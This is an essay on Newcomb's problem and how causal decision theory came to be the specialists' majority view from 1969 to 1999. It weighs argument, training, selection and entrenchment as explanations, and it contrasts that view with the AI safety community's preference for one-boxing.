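# How training, incentives and disciplinary norms shaped the standing of causal decision theory

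## Newcomb's problem, the two theories, and what needs explaining

Causal decision theory (CDT) says that you should choose the act you can expect to cause the best results, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), says that you should choose the act that would be the best news. The two agree in most ordinary decisions, because an act is usually good news about an outcome only when it helps to cause that outcome. They disagree in some unusual cases, the best known of which is Newcomb's problem. Most philosophers who specialise in decision theory accept CDT. Philosophers as a whole are split over Newcomb's problem, and the AI safety community (the researchers and writers around the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and bodies such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) mostly gives the answer that conflicts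 with CDT. Such a close match between opinion and community might have social causes, or it might arise because some communities have studied the arguments harder than others.

### The problem

You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before you arrived, a predictor that had been right 99% of the time in the past predicted your choice. It put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone, and then it left. You know all of this.

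| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick (1969) introduced it to other philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Nozick asked readers to imagine a being whose predictions they had enormous confidence in and which, as far as they knew, had never been wrong about them, but he didn't give a percentage for its accuracy. The 99% figure comes from *Functional Decision Theory*, a MIRI paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), and lets us calculate the expected payoffs.

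### What each theory computes

The evidential theory was there first. According to a preface that Cambridge University Press put online, *Preface to this edition* (2016), most philosophers in 1969 knew decision theory in the form that Richard Jeffrey had given it. On Jeffrey's account you value an act by averaging its possible payoffs, and you weight each payoff by how probable it is given that you perform the act:

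V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here A is an act, S is a state of the world (in this case "the opaque box is full" or "the opaque box is empty"), u(A, S) is the utility of doing A when S holds, and the sum runs over all the states. If every dollar counts as one unit of utility, the two acts come out as follows:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

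The evidential theorist takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were barely better than chance, because by her calculation one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005.

David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory*, a paper of 1981, opened with the complaint that the best-known form of decision theory never mentions causal relations. His version brings them in through what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a complete statement of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, writes Lewis's formula like this:

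U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)

K ranges over the dependency hypotheses, and V(A & K) is the value of doing A if K is how things stand. The important change is in the weights. P(K) is not conditional on the act, so in this calculation the news that you are about to do A cannot make a convenient hypothesis any more probable. Two hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem: that the million is there whichever option you take, and that it is missing whichever option you take. Let p be your probability that it is there. Then:

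U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 whatever p is. Other causal theorists wrote the formula differently, some using conditionals of the form "if I were to do A, S would hold", but their versions give the same answer on Newcomb's problem.

Causal and evidential theorists agree that two-boxers can expect to get much less than one-boxers. A causal theorist who knows that she is about to take both boxes will think the opaque box is probably empty. She will put p at about 0.01 and expect about $11,000, the same figure the evidential theorist gives for two-boxing. They disagree about what to compare that $11,000 with. The evidential theorist compares it with the $990,000 that a one-boxer can expect, while the causal theorist compares it with the $10,000 she would expect if she left the transparent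 box behind and the contents of the opaque box stayed the same.

### Dominance

The dominance principle supports the causal verdict and requires no probabilities. One act dominates another if it does better in every state of the world. In the table above, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one in each column.

Without some restriction, the dominance principle can recommend clearly bad choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying affects whether he passes. Everyone therefore agrees that dominance applies only to some ways of dividing up the states, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is largely about which ones.

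One proposal is that dominance reasoning applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. That would rule out the dominance argument here, since your choice is strong evidence of what is in the box. Nozick considered this restriction in his original essay and rejected it. He explained why in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 *Scientific American* column in which Martin Gardner had him answer readers' letters. Suppose a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a dominant gene that kills in early middle age and also produces a tendency toward scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but he reasons that choosing it would be a sign that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice is evidence of who his father is but has no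 influence on it. Nozick concluded that dominance holds wherever the acts cannot influence the states, and causal theorists have applied it in that form ever since.

Nozick wrote that nobody can settle a hard case merely by producing a similar easy one, because whatever makes the hard case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. Yudkowsky and Soares found such a difference in that a good predictor reasons about you, while a gene does not. On their functional decision theory (FDT), you should choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs, including inside a predictor. An FDT agent therefore takes one box and expects $990,000, but in medical cases like Nozick's she ignores the gene and does what she enjoys.

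Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that dominance can settle which theory is right. Two-boxing dominates if you imagine changing your act while the prediction stays fixed, but it loses if you imagine changing your act while the match between act and prediction stays fixed. Nozick had already printed the two tables side by side, showing that neither act dominates when the columns are labeled "predicts correctly" and "predicts incorrectly". On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, every method of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance, so appealing to one of these notions just restates the theory it came from.

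The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the critics' own test, which judges a theory by how much utility its followers tend to collect. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to *Scientific American* in defence of two-boxing, had objected to such calculations decades earlier. He said they compare the average one-boxer with the average two-boxer, when the question was what one particular person stands to gain from each option. Causal theorists usually make this point by saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Each camp's favourite test assumes that camp's answer. Intelligent people can therefore disagree for a long time without anyone making an obvious blunder, so it is natural to ask what else steers them to one side or the other.

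### Three facts to explain

People disagree about the problem, as Nozick noticed from the beginning. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* quotes his remark that people "seem to divide almost evenly" and that many of them think the other half is being silly. The first 148 letters that reached *Scientific American* included 89 for one box and 37 for two. Of the rest, 13 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five recommended cheating, and four denied that the predictor could exist. Readers who write to a magazine are not a representative sample, but the letters do show that the disagreement came before any large academic literature on the subject and did not depend on one. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, with 39.0% for two boxes and 31.2% for one.

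Specialists strongly favour two-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes CDT as the prevailing form of decision theory among those who distinguish it from EDT. Sources opposed to CDT give similar accounts. Arbital's *Causal decision theories*, a page on an explanatory wiki that reflects the AI safety community's outlook, describes CDT as the dominant theory in academia as of 2016. *Two-boxing is irrational*, an academic defence of one-boxing, concedes that many and perhaps most philosophers who have considered the matter see two-boxing as the only rational option.

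The AI safety community, by contrast, leans heavily toward one-boxing. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, a LessWrong discussion, reports very large majorities for one-boxing in two of the site's annual reader surveys. LessWrong readers and AI safety researchers are different groups, so the surveys are only indirect evidence of what the researchers think, but they fit what the community has written. Both the MIRI paper on FDT and LessWrong's reference page *Causal Decision Theory* treat the causal answer as a defect to be fixed.

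An explanation of one of these facts may not explain the others. People may divide because the problem appeals to two sound habits of thought at once, or because they fill in its details differently, but neither would explain why the division lines up with profession. If two-boxing is correct, the specialists' lean toward it is easy to understand, and the AI safety community's lean toward one-boxing is harder to explain. The reverse holds if one-boxing is correct.

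Someone's choice of boxes also doesn't show which theory they accept, which matters because polls mostly record only the choice. Ellery Eells argued that a reflective follower of EDT would take both boxes, because once she knows her own beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction. Wolfgang Spohn built a causal model of the problem in which CDT recommends taking one box. FDT's supporters take one box but reject EDT. Isaac Asimov wrote to *Scientific American* that he would take both boxes without hesitation, as a gesture in favour of free will, which is a reason unrelated to CDT.

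### Five explanations and what they predict

Specialists would probably explain their support for two-boxing by saying that the arguments for it are better and that they have understood them. If so, individuals should change their minds as they come to grasp the arguments, and the change should depend on how well they understand them rather than on who taught them. Careful people in other fields who work through the same papers should also drift towards two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares are awkward for this prediction. They know the causal literature, cite its founders, and borrow a representation theorem (a proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility) from the causal theorist James Joyce, yet they take one box. Someone who credits the specialists' view to better arguments has to say either that the pair are mistaken or that the specialists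 have not yet weighed a new argument properly.

A training effect is a change of opinion that comes from studying a subject, by whatever route. Students may be persuaded by arguments, but they may also pick up a habit of drawing causal diagrams, defer to a supervisor, or learn which answer marks a beginner. Training and the better-arguments hypothesis both predict that individuals will change their minds, so before-and-after evidence cannot tell them apart, but the direction of the change could. If students change their minds out of deference, students of one-boxers should become one-boxers, and a department's graduates should agree with its teachers more than with equally well-read people elsewhere.

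Selection predicts no change within individuals. A student who finds one-boxing obvious may see little point in a literature largely concerned with refining CDT and work on something else, while one who finds two-boxing obvious sees open problems and stays. Most specialists would then be two-boxers even though nobody had changed their mind. A single survey that finds more two-boxing among specialists than among students is equally good evidence for training and for selection. Separating the two explanations requires following the same people over time, or at least finding out what future specialists thought before they specialised.

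The same question arises for the AI safety community. The LessWrong discussion of polls noted that several other groups with LessWrong-like members also favoured one-boxing, and left open whether the site had influenced them or whether people of that type prefer one-boxing anyway. In another thread, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a commenter described being won over to one-boxing by several considerations, including that Newcomb-like problems might turn up in real life. Training or good arguments would produce this kind of change within an individual, but the account is one person's recollection, on a site where such conversions are welcome.

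The effect of publication rewards is harder to predict, because they could help or hurt CDT. Referees who take CDT for granted might readily accept papers that assume it and demand more from papers that reject it. In that case published work should favour CDT more than the private opinions of the people who write it, and an anonymous poll should find some one-boxers who don't defend that view in print. But novelty also helps a paper get published, and an ingenious attack on the majority view is more novel than another defence of it. If that effect is stronger, published work should favour CDT less than the profession does. Because publication rewards could explain either pattern, finding one of them supports the explanation only if its proponents predicted that pattern in advance.

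The remaining candidate explanation is an early lead that teaching and citation reinforced. Suppose the causal theory got ahead around 1980, for whatever reason. Its supporters would then have written the surveys and textbooks from which the next generation learned, and newcomers would have cited what everyone else cited. If so, we should expect the majority to outlast changes in the balance of argument, and a community with a different starting point to have a different default. There are some signs of this process in the teaching literature. Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* presents Jeffrey's theory and its trouble with Newcomb's problem, then suggests CDT as the better response. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many texts on decision theory leave out Newcomb's problem and similar cases altogether. Students who learn from those books get no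 push towards either answer, so any influence teaching has on opinion about the problem must be mainly on the minority who study the subject further.

A larger problem for the entrenchment explanation is that Jeffrey's evidential theory was already the familiar one when Nozick published. If an early lead were enough, the evidential theory should have kept it, so something else must explain how the causal theory became the majority view. Entrenchment may still explain why it remained the majority view afterwards. The five explanations can all be partly right in this way, and the main uncertainty is how much each contributed and when.

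### Causes and reasons

Two-boxing might be right even if most specialists two-box because their supervisors did. Nozick addressed a similar point in Gardner's column when he discussed C. S. Lewis's claim that no determinist can rationally believe in determinism, since by the determinist's own account something caused the belief. Nozick replied that the causes of a belief may "go through" reasons. It may be a causal truth about someone that only good arguments convince her. He added that we do not mind our beliefs having causes when the causes are of the right kind. You know there is a magazine in front of you partly because the magazine causes you to think so. If psychologists were stimulating your brain to give you the same impression, you would not know a magazine was there, even if one was.

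The second half of that example shows what a social explanation can do. The discovery about your brain takes away your reason for trusting your belief, but it does not make the belief false, because the magazine is really there even in the psychologists' laboratory. In the same way, if specialists would have come to favour two boxes whether or not the arguments were any good, then their agreement gives an outsider no evidence for two-boxing. The dominance argument would be as strong or as weak as it was before.

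The test is harder to apply to decision theory than to magazines. We can't see a principle of rational choice as we can see a magazine, so it is unclear what it would mean for the truth of CDT to cause people to believe it. In practice, we can instead ask whether people respond to reasons, that is, whether they change their views when a good objection appears and whether they would have reached different views had the arguments been different.

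That question applies to one-boxers as much as to two-boxers. Nozick made a similar point about a reader who gave up philosophy for natural science because he feared that his mind might be built to find the will free whether or not it was. Nozick asked whether the same worry also applied to conclusions in the natural sciences. The reference page on LessWrong gives a social explanation for the persistence of CDT in universities, that academics "declined to permit themselves to receive outside communications", but gives none for the near-unanimity of its own readers. Those readers also share a reading list, choose their own company, and learn early which answer the people they admire have given. Good arguments may have persuaded some of them and some of the specialists, but a large majority is no better evidence of that in one group than in the other.

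## How causal decision theory was built and accepted, 1969 to 1999

When Nozick published his essay in 1969, most philosophers knew only Jeffrey's evidential theory, and no causal rival had been published. By 1999 a causal theorist could open a book by reporting that most of the field agreed with him about the cases where the two theories conflict. In the main texts of those thirty years, philosophers often say frankly how they came to hold their views, so these texts are a good place to look for signs of persuasion by argument.

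### A verdict before a theory

Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts that Nozick heard of Newcomb's problem at a cocktail party, wrote about it in his dissertation and then published his essay on it, which set off what the *Journal of Philosophy* called "Newcombmania". He presented the problem as a conflict between dominance and maximising expected utility as calculated by Jeffrey's formula. He sided with dominance wherever acts cannot influence the states, but gave no general formula for expected utility that would agree with it.

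In *Letter to David Lewis*, written in May 1972 and published eight years later, Robert Stalnaker proposed weighting each outcome by P(A > S), the probability of the conditional "if A were the case, S would be the case" (Stalnaker 1980). Jeffrey had used the conditional probability P(S | A). On an account of conditionals that Stalnaker had already worked out, A > S is true if S holds in the possible world most like ours among those where A is true.

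Stalnaker argued that someone deliberating wants to compare what will happen if she acts with what would happen if she did something else. P(S | A) can be high merely because A is a sign of S. He wrote that only "an ostrich" would count that as a reason for doing A, since she would be changing the evidence while knowing that she was not changing the facts. He accepted that someone who has just taken both boxes should bet that the million isn't there, but argued that she has no reason to wish she had chosen otherwise, because a different choice would have changed only the fair betting odds.

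When Stalnaker wrote the letter, he had only just discovered Nozick's puzzle. He reported an "intuitive reaction" that the dominating act was the only rational choice, then noticed that this seemed to conflict with maximising expected utility. His formula removed the conflict. He already wanted to take two boxes and looked for a theory that supported that choice. This is a common and respectable way to do philosophy, but it means the letter is not evidence that causal decision theory persuades people to take two boxes.

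Stalnaker's 1972 letter is no better evidence for deference, since there was then no causal school to join and no majority to please. Selection fits the letter more easily, because people who shared Stalnaker's reaction had reason to build a new theory, while those who found one-boxing obvious could leave Jeffrey's theory as it was.

### The smoking case

Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought Stalnaker's idea to a wider public in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1976). The paper first circulated as a discussion paper from a Northwestern University centre for economics and management science, and appeared in a book in 1978. They began by observing that someone weighing a major decision reasonably asks what would happen if he performed each act. They then distinguished two quantities that Jeffrey's theory had treated as one. *Value* measures how welcome the news of an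 act would be, and *utility* measures how well the act would serve the agent's goals.

In the best-known illustration, a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking does not cause cancer. The statistician R. A. Fisher once suggested something of the kind. He was wrong, but philosophers use the idea as a fiction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the population carries the gene, and that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers smoke. Whether or not they smoke, 50% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers get cancer. Your enjoyment of smoking would add 5 units of utility, and cancer would subtract 100.

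| | Probability of cancer given the act | Value (evidential) | Probability that you would get cancer if you did the act | Utility (causal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 46% | −41 | 30% | −25 |
| Abstain | 14% | −14 | 30% | −30 |

The evidential columns assume that 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers carry the gene. The causal columns use your probability of cancer before you choose, 30%, because in this story nothing you do now can change it. If you apply Jeffrey's formula directly, abstaining scores higher, so you would give up a harmless pleasure to avoid learning something unpleasant. Under the causal formula, smoking scores higher by 5, which is the value of the pleasure.

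Dominance would have been enough for that case. Stalnaker's letter contained a harder one, in which a man thinks it equally likely that the gene explains the correlation and that smoking causes cancer. Neither act dominates here, because he does better to abstain if smoking is the cause. With the same statistics, his probability of getting cancer if he smoked is half of 30% plus half of 46%, or 38%. If he abstained, it would be half of 30% plus half of 14%, or 22%. Smoking has a utility of −33 and abstaining −22, so he should abstain, even though the causal formula counts only half of the 32-point gap in the statistics. The same rule handles both the pure case and the mixed one, an advantage over dominance alone that someone with no opinion about predictors could appreciate.

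Much of the persuasion relied on the smoking case. *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), Brad Armendt's dissertation, listed Fisher's gene with Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma as the "causal counterexamples" that had brought theories like Jeffrey's under attack. Many people who hesitate over Newcomb's problem don't hesitate over the smoking case, so if the two problems have the same structure, they ought to two-box. One-boxers who accept FDT deny that the structure is the same.

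The causal theory also depends on a particular reading of "if". *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that in ordinary English we often reason backwards from a supposition to its causes. We say of someone obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. Read that way, "if I took only one box, the predictor would have foreseen it" sounds true, and the conditional favours one-boxing. Gibbard and Harper can legitimately stipulate, as the paper allows, that they mean the other reading, which holds the past fixed. But the conditionals then give no independent support to the causal view, because they already assume its answer about what to hold fixed. Critics were disputing Gibbard and Harper's treatment of these conditionals in print by 1978.

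### Several versions, one theory

Conditionals also raised a technical difficulty. There may be no fact about how a coin you never tossed would have landed. If so, "if I tossed it, it would land heads" and "if I tossed it, it would land tails" may both fail to be true, and their probabilities might not add up to one, although the formula requires them to. Brian Skyrms avoided the problem by dropping the conditionals. He separated the relevant facts that the agent's act may influence from those it cannot, worked out how good the act would be under each possible arrangement of the second group, and averaged the results, weighting each by the probability of its arrangement.

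Lewis wrote in *Causal decision theory* that the versions have more in common "than meets the eye", and he compared them using his dependency hypotheses, which the agent likewise cannot influence. If there is a fact about what would happen under each option, a dependency hypothesis amounts to a list of conditionals, one for each option. In Newcomb's problem, one list reads "if I took one box the million would be there, and if I took both it would be there", and on the other, the million would be missing either way. The probability of A > S is then the total probability of the lists on which doing A leads to S. Averaging over the lists, as Lewis did, therefore gives the same utility as averaging over the conditionals, as Gibbard and Harper did. Lewis denied that there was a fact about how the coin would land, but as Gallow explains, he thought there was a fact about what its chances would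 be, and the lists can record those chances.

He was largely right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions give equivalent advice wherever a case meets their background assumptions. Armendt, writing in the 1980s, counted four versions (Gibbard and Harper's, Skyrms's, Lewis's and Howard Sobel's) and judged them very much alike in spirit, though different in philosophically significant ways. Rabinowicz's *Letters from Long Ago* revisits a discussion of the details that he had with Lewis and Sobel in the early 1980s.

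The people who arrived at causal decision theory had been talking to each other, so their agreement gives an outsider weaker evidence for the theory than if they had reached it independently. Stalnaker wrote to Lewis in 1972. Lewis spoke about Newcomb's problem at a conference on conditional expected utility in Pittsburgh in 1978, and thanked Stalnaker in the published version. But the group went on arguing with Lewis about which version of the theory was best, which they would have had little reason to do if deference to him had held them together.

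Causal decision theory also benefited from a change in philosophical fashion. Philosophers in the positivist tradition distrusted causation because nobody could define it in terms of what we observe, so a decision theory that did without it looked cleaner to them. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, notes that evidential theorists have historically tended to find causality suspect. By the late 1970s positivism had lost much of its influence, and Stalnaker and Lewis had given exact accounts of the conditionals that people use to talk about causes, so a theory built on causation met less resistance than it would have a generation earlier.

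A more tolerant attitude to causation may partly explain how the causal theory overtook a rival with a head start, which entrenchment alone cannot explain. It cannot be the main explanation, because it only makes a causal theory permissible and gives nobody a reason to want one. The cases provided that reason, and nearly all of the founders' stated reasons are about them.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

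One-boxers had their own argument from Newcomb's original story, in which they go home with $1 million and two-boxers with $1,000. Their taunt got its name from Lewis's four-page paper of 1981, *Why Ain'cha Rich?* Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose. He quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone is good at predicting behaviour "and rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded".

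Causal theorists still give this answer, and some treat it as settling the matter, though Lewis did not. He asked whether one-boxers ought to accept the moral too, or whether it was just one more piece of two-boxer doctrine. To find out, he imagined that the predictor instead leaves the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally by the *evidential* theory's standard.

If one-boxing is irrational by that standard, the predictor will leave the million for one-boxers. One-boxing is then excellent news, which makes it rational by the same standard. If two-boxing is irrational, the million goes to two-boxers, which makes two-boxing rational. If the options tie, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. Two-boxing is then better by the visible thousand, so the options don't tie. Each case leads to a contradiction, so the new problem is impossible.

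A predictor can therefore foreseeably enrich people who are irrational by the causal standard, but nobody can do the same for people who are irrational by the evidential standard. A one-boxer can consistently conclude that no rational person need expect to be poor in this way. Lewis said he regretted the result. "So it's a standoff", he wrote, and each side could consistently keep its view.

Later work has mostly supported him. In *Richness and rationality*, Adam Bales argues that the argument from riches cannot resolve the dispute, and he finds the same view in both Lewis and Terence Horgan, who were on opposite sides of it. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow stages a debate in which a two-boxer, pressed on why she isn't rich, arrives at a new causal theory. This theory judges rationality by how much wealth you create in the long run, not by how much you happen to have. The reply that Lewis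 quoted evidently did not satisfy everyone, since the new theory is meant to improve on it.

Lewis's paper counts against the claim that specialists two-box because they have seen one-boxing refuted. Lewis, the most prominent two-boxer of the period, looked for a refutation along these lines and reported that he didn't have one. He probably wouldn't have published that if he had been determined to enforce an orthodoxy. He said that two-boxers were convinced by the simpler thought that if they took only one box, they would be poorer by a thousand than if they took both. He offered no further argument to people who don't find that thought decisive.

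### What the evidentialists gave up

The reaction of people with a stake in the evidential theory is more informative. In the early 1980s, its two leading defenders, Eells and Jeffrey himself, tried to show that the theory, properly applied, gives the same recommendations as the causal theory.

Eells's argument that a reflective evidentialist would take both boxes is known as the tickle defence. The gene in the smoking story presumably influences your choice by giving you a craving, which you can feel before you act on it. Once you have noticed the craving, smoking is no further evidence that you have the gene. Among people with that craving, smokers get cancer no more often than abstainers, so you may smoke under Jeffrey's formula. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, once you know the beliefs and desires you choose from, your choice is no further evidence of what was predicted.

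Lewis objected in 1981 that some people don't know their own beliefs and desires, and that a theory of rational choice should advise them too. Paul Horwich added that even someone who knows her beliefs and desires perfectly might not know how they produce her choice. She may doubt that she maximises expected utility, in which case her choice still gives her new information. Arif Ahmed, a recent defender of the evidential theory, has suggested that agents cannot apply a decision rule without this self-knowledge. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on his book, replies that a decision theory only specifies which act the agent should choose and does not require her to be able to work it out. In 1984 Eells produced a second version of his defence, which treated deliberation as a process, to address worries like Horwich's. Sobel still objected that it did not make the evidential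 and causal theories agree in every case, and that where the evidential theory did give the right advice, it did so for the wrong reasons.

Jeffrey's proposal, in the 1983 edition of his book *The Logic of Decision*, was that you should choose only acts that are *ratifiable*. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the assumption that you have finally decided to do it. The proposal treats deciding and acting as two events, and supposes that the predictor has foreseen the decision. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected payoffs are these:

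| | Then take one box | Then take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Having decided on one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Having decided on both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

In each row, you already know from your decision what the predictor probably did, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Anyone who had decided to take one box would therefore do better to take both, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. The method fails if the predictor can also foresee when you will decide one thing and do another, because your act is then evidence about the prediction that your decision did not provide.

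Both proposals kept causation out of the formula but gave up the one-box verdict, which had made the evidential theory distinctive. Vassend says they imitate causal reasoning, because each holds fixed whatever produces the misleading correlation. Eells and Jeffrey would have replied that if their theory can do this without mentioning causes, then a decision theory doesn't need to mention them.

Jeffrey had built the theory and had more reason than anyone to defend its answers. When a theory's own author changes it to escape a counterexample, the most likely explanation is that he finds the counterexample convincing. In 1981 there was no causal establishment whose approval he needed. His revision is perhaps the best evidence in the episode that arguments changed people's minds, and it suggests that the cases, especially the smoking case, were the arguments that did so. However, it is evidence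 about two-boxing and not about the causal theory, which neither man adopted.

### When authors began to speak of a consensus

The texts also show roughly when the causal theory became orthodox. In 1981 Lewis still called the noncausal theory the "usual" one and described opinion on Newcomb's problem as divided, with himself on one side. Armendt's 1983 dissertation described Jeffrey's theory as under attack but not displaced. *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984), a Stanford dissertation, presented as a personal belief the view that dominance gives the rational answer and that the problem is therefore a counterexample to Jeffrey's theory. When Armendt published a foundation for the causal theory in 1986, he called it "philosophically the most adequate" theory available, which is a judgment of its merits and not evidence of how many people held it.

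The claim of wide support appears in 1999, when, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce reported a "broad (albeit not universal) consensus" that the causal theory gives the right answers where the two theories disagree. The label therefore seems to date from between the mid-1980s and the end of the 1990s, well after the main arguments were published. Joyce was a causal theorist and might have overestimated his side's support, but opponents have since described the theory's standing in much the same way.

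In the next paragraph Joyce called the theory "something of a mess" because it lacked an acceptable representation theorem, which he thought any decision theory must have before anyone can take it seriously. Such a theorem derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Without one, it is unclear whether the theory's central quantity makes sense across the full range of decisions. The mathematician Ethan Bolker had proved such a theorem for Jeffrey's theory, and Joyce considered it the standard for judging all others.

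Gibbard had already addressed the problem by adapting a theorem of Leonard Savage's, and Armendt by adapting one of Peter Fishburn's. Joyce found both results interesting but neither ideal, and he argued that Savage's framework, which many causal theorists had been relying on, could not solve the problem.

Joyce's own solution was to treat both theories as special cases of one. An act's expected utility, on his account, depends on how probable each state is *on the supposition* that you perform the act:

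expected utility of A = Σ P(S, supposing A) × u(A, S)

You can suppose that you do A in two ways. If you provisionally add it to what you already know, the probability is the ordinary conditional one and the formula is Jeffrey's. If you imagine a situation in which you do A and which otherwise departs as little as possible from the actual one, the formula is the causal one. Joyce extended Bolker's theorem to supposition in general, so a single proof covers both theories. He also improved the evidential side by proving a version of Bolker's theorem that fixes the agent's probabilities uniquely.

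The theorem removed an objection to the causal theory but gave no reason to prefer it. Joyce wrote that there was no longer any purely formal ground for choosing between the theories, and that the result should comfort causal theorists first of all.

The consensus therefore formed before the theory had what Joyce, its leading exponent, considered the minimum foundation. This order could be a sign of entrenchment, with the profession settling on a view and finding its justification afterwards. It could also have come about without any social pressure, if philosophers trusted their judgement about the smoking gene more than the demand for a theorem. Physicists have often used a method that gave the right answers years before mathematicians proved it sound. But the order does rule out the explanation that specialists became causal theorists because the theory was technically superior, since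 by Joyce's own assessment the evidential theory was ahead on technical grounds until 1999.

His introduction has a joke that bears on selection. He tells readers that a "patsy gene" causes both an interest in decision theory and a lifetime of bad choices, and that anyone who turns to page 3 has it. Turning the page is harmless in itself and leads to an enjoyable book. Readers who turn it have faced a Newcomb problem and, he says, chosen wisely. At the end of the introduction he admits that he made up the gene and says he opened with it "to weed out unsympathetic readers". He was not serious, but a literature in which accepting the causal verdict is a condition of entry could weed out such readers without anyone intending it.

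### Dissent, and Egan's counterexamples

Dissent from causal decision theory continued in prominent venues, which suggests that entrenchment had not closed the subject. Horgan's *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981) appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's most prominent journals, in the same year that Lewis published his two papers. Huw Price defended evidential reasoning in 1986, and Horwich promoted one-boxing in a 1987 book. Cambridge University Press, which had also published Joyce, published Ahmed's full-length case for the evidential theory in 2014. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden argued for one-boxing again in 2016. Nozick also kept returning to the problem (Schmidtz and Wright 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). In his last treatment of it, in 1993, he proposed giving weight to both causal and evidential considerations.

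These publications show that a good dissenting paper could get into print, but not how a newcomer would have encountered it. In the opening pages of the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the causal theory, Paul Weirich, a causal theorist, says that an agent should "perform an efficacious act rather than an auspicious act" when the two conflict, which is the point in dispute. He reports Ahmed's objections fairly briefly, remarks that they rest on controversial assumptions about sequences of choices, and adds that a common way of evaluating sequences answers them. A student who starts there will find the dissenters' names and arguments, but presented as objections to an already established view.

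A better test of entrenchment is how causal theorists responded when their own theory faced proposed counterexamples, as Jeffrey's had with the smoking case. Andy Egan published several in 2007. In one, a woman is deciding whether to shoot a rival. She will be much better off if she shoots and hits, and much worse off if she shoots and misses. She has practised and her aim is good. But she knows of a brain lesion that makes people attempt murder and also makes them miss, and most people who shoot have it.

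Suppose a hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. If she has the lesion she is certain to miss, and if she doesn't she is certain to hit. The lesion is present in 90% of those who shoot and 10% of those who don't. She thinks there is a one in eight chance that she will shoot, so her probability of having the lesion is 20%. On the causal theory, which uses that figure, shooting has a utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so she should shoot. But if she decides to shoot, she will have strong evidence that she is about to miss. Egan thought it obvious that she should not shoot, and many readers have agreed.

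Egan did not want to revive the evidential theory, which he thought the older cases had refuted. Fusco (2022), in *Counterfactuals and the Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma*, explains why his diagnosis was nonetheless hard for causal theorists to accept. Under the causal theory, as Egan described it, you hold fixed your *initial* views about how the world is causally arranged. He suggested that in some cases you should instead use the views you expect to have once you have acted. In Stalnaker's notation, that means replacing P(A > S) with P(A > S | A). But in any world where you do A, the nearest world where you do A is that world itself, so A > S is true there exactly when S is. The new weight therefore equals P(S | A), which is the weight Jeffrey used. Gibbard and Harper had noted this equation in their original paper. A causal theorist who followed Egan's suggestion in every case would end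 up recommending whatever the evidential theory recommends, including one-boxing and giving up cigarettes.

Most causal theorists chose to defend or repair their theory, and the main repair treats deliberation as a process. As the woman leans toward shooting, she gains evidence that she has the lesion, and she should update on it before going further. If q is her current probability of shooting, her probability of having the lesion is 0.1 + 0.8q and the utility of shooting is 8 − 16q. That utility starts at 6, when q = 1/8, and falls as she becomes more inclined to shoot, reaching zero at q = 1/2. At that point she is indifferent, and the theory no longer advises her to shoot. Harper's *Decision dynamics and rational choice*, in the same volume as Fusco's paper, reviews cases of this kind. An appendix by Sona Ghosh follows Joyce's version of the lesion case to the point where deliberation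 settles. Shooting, not shooting and a mixture of the two all have equal causal utility there, and her calculations favour the mixture.

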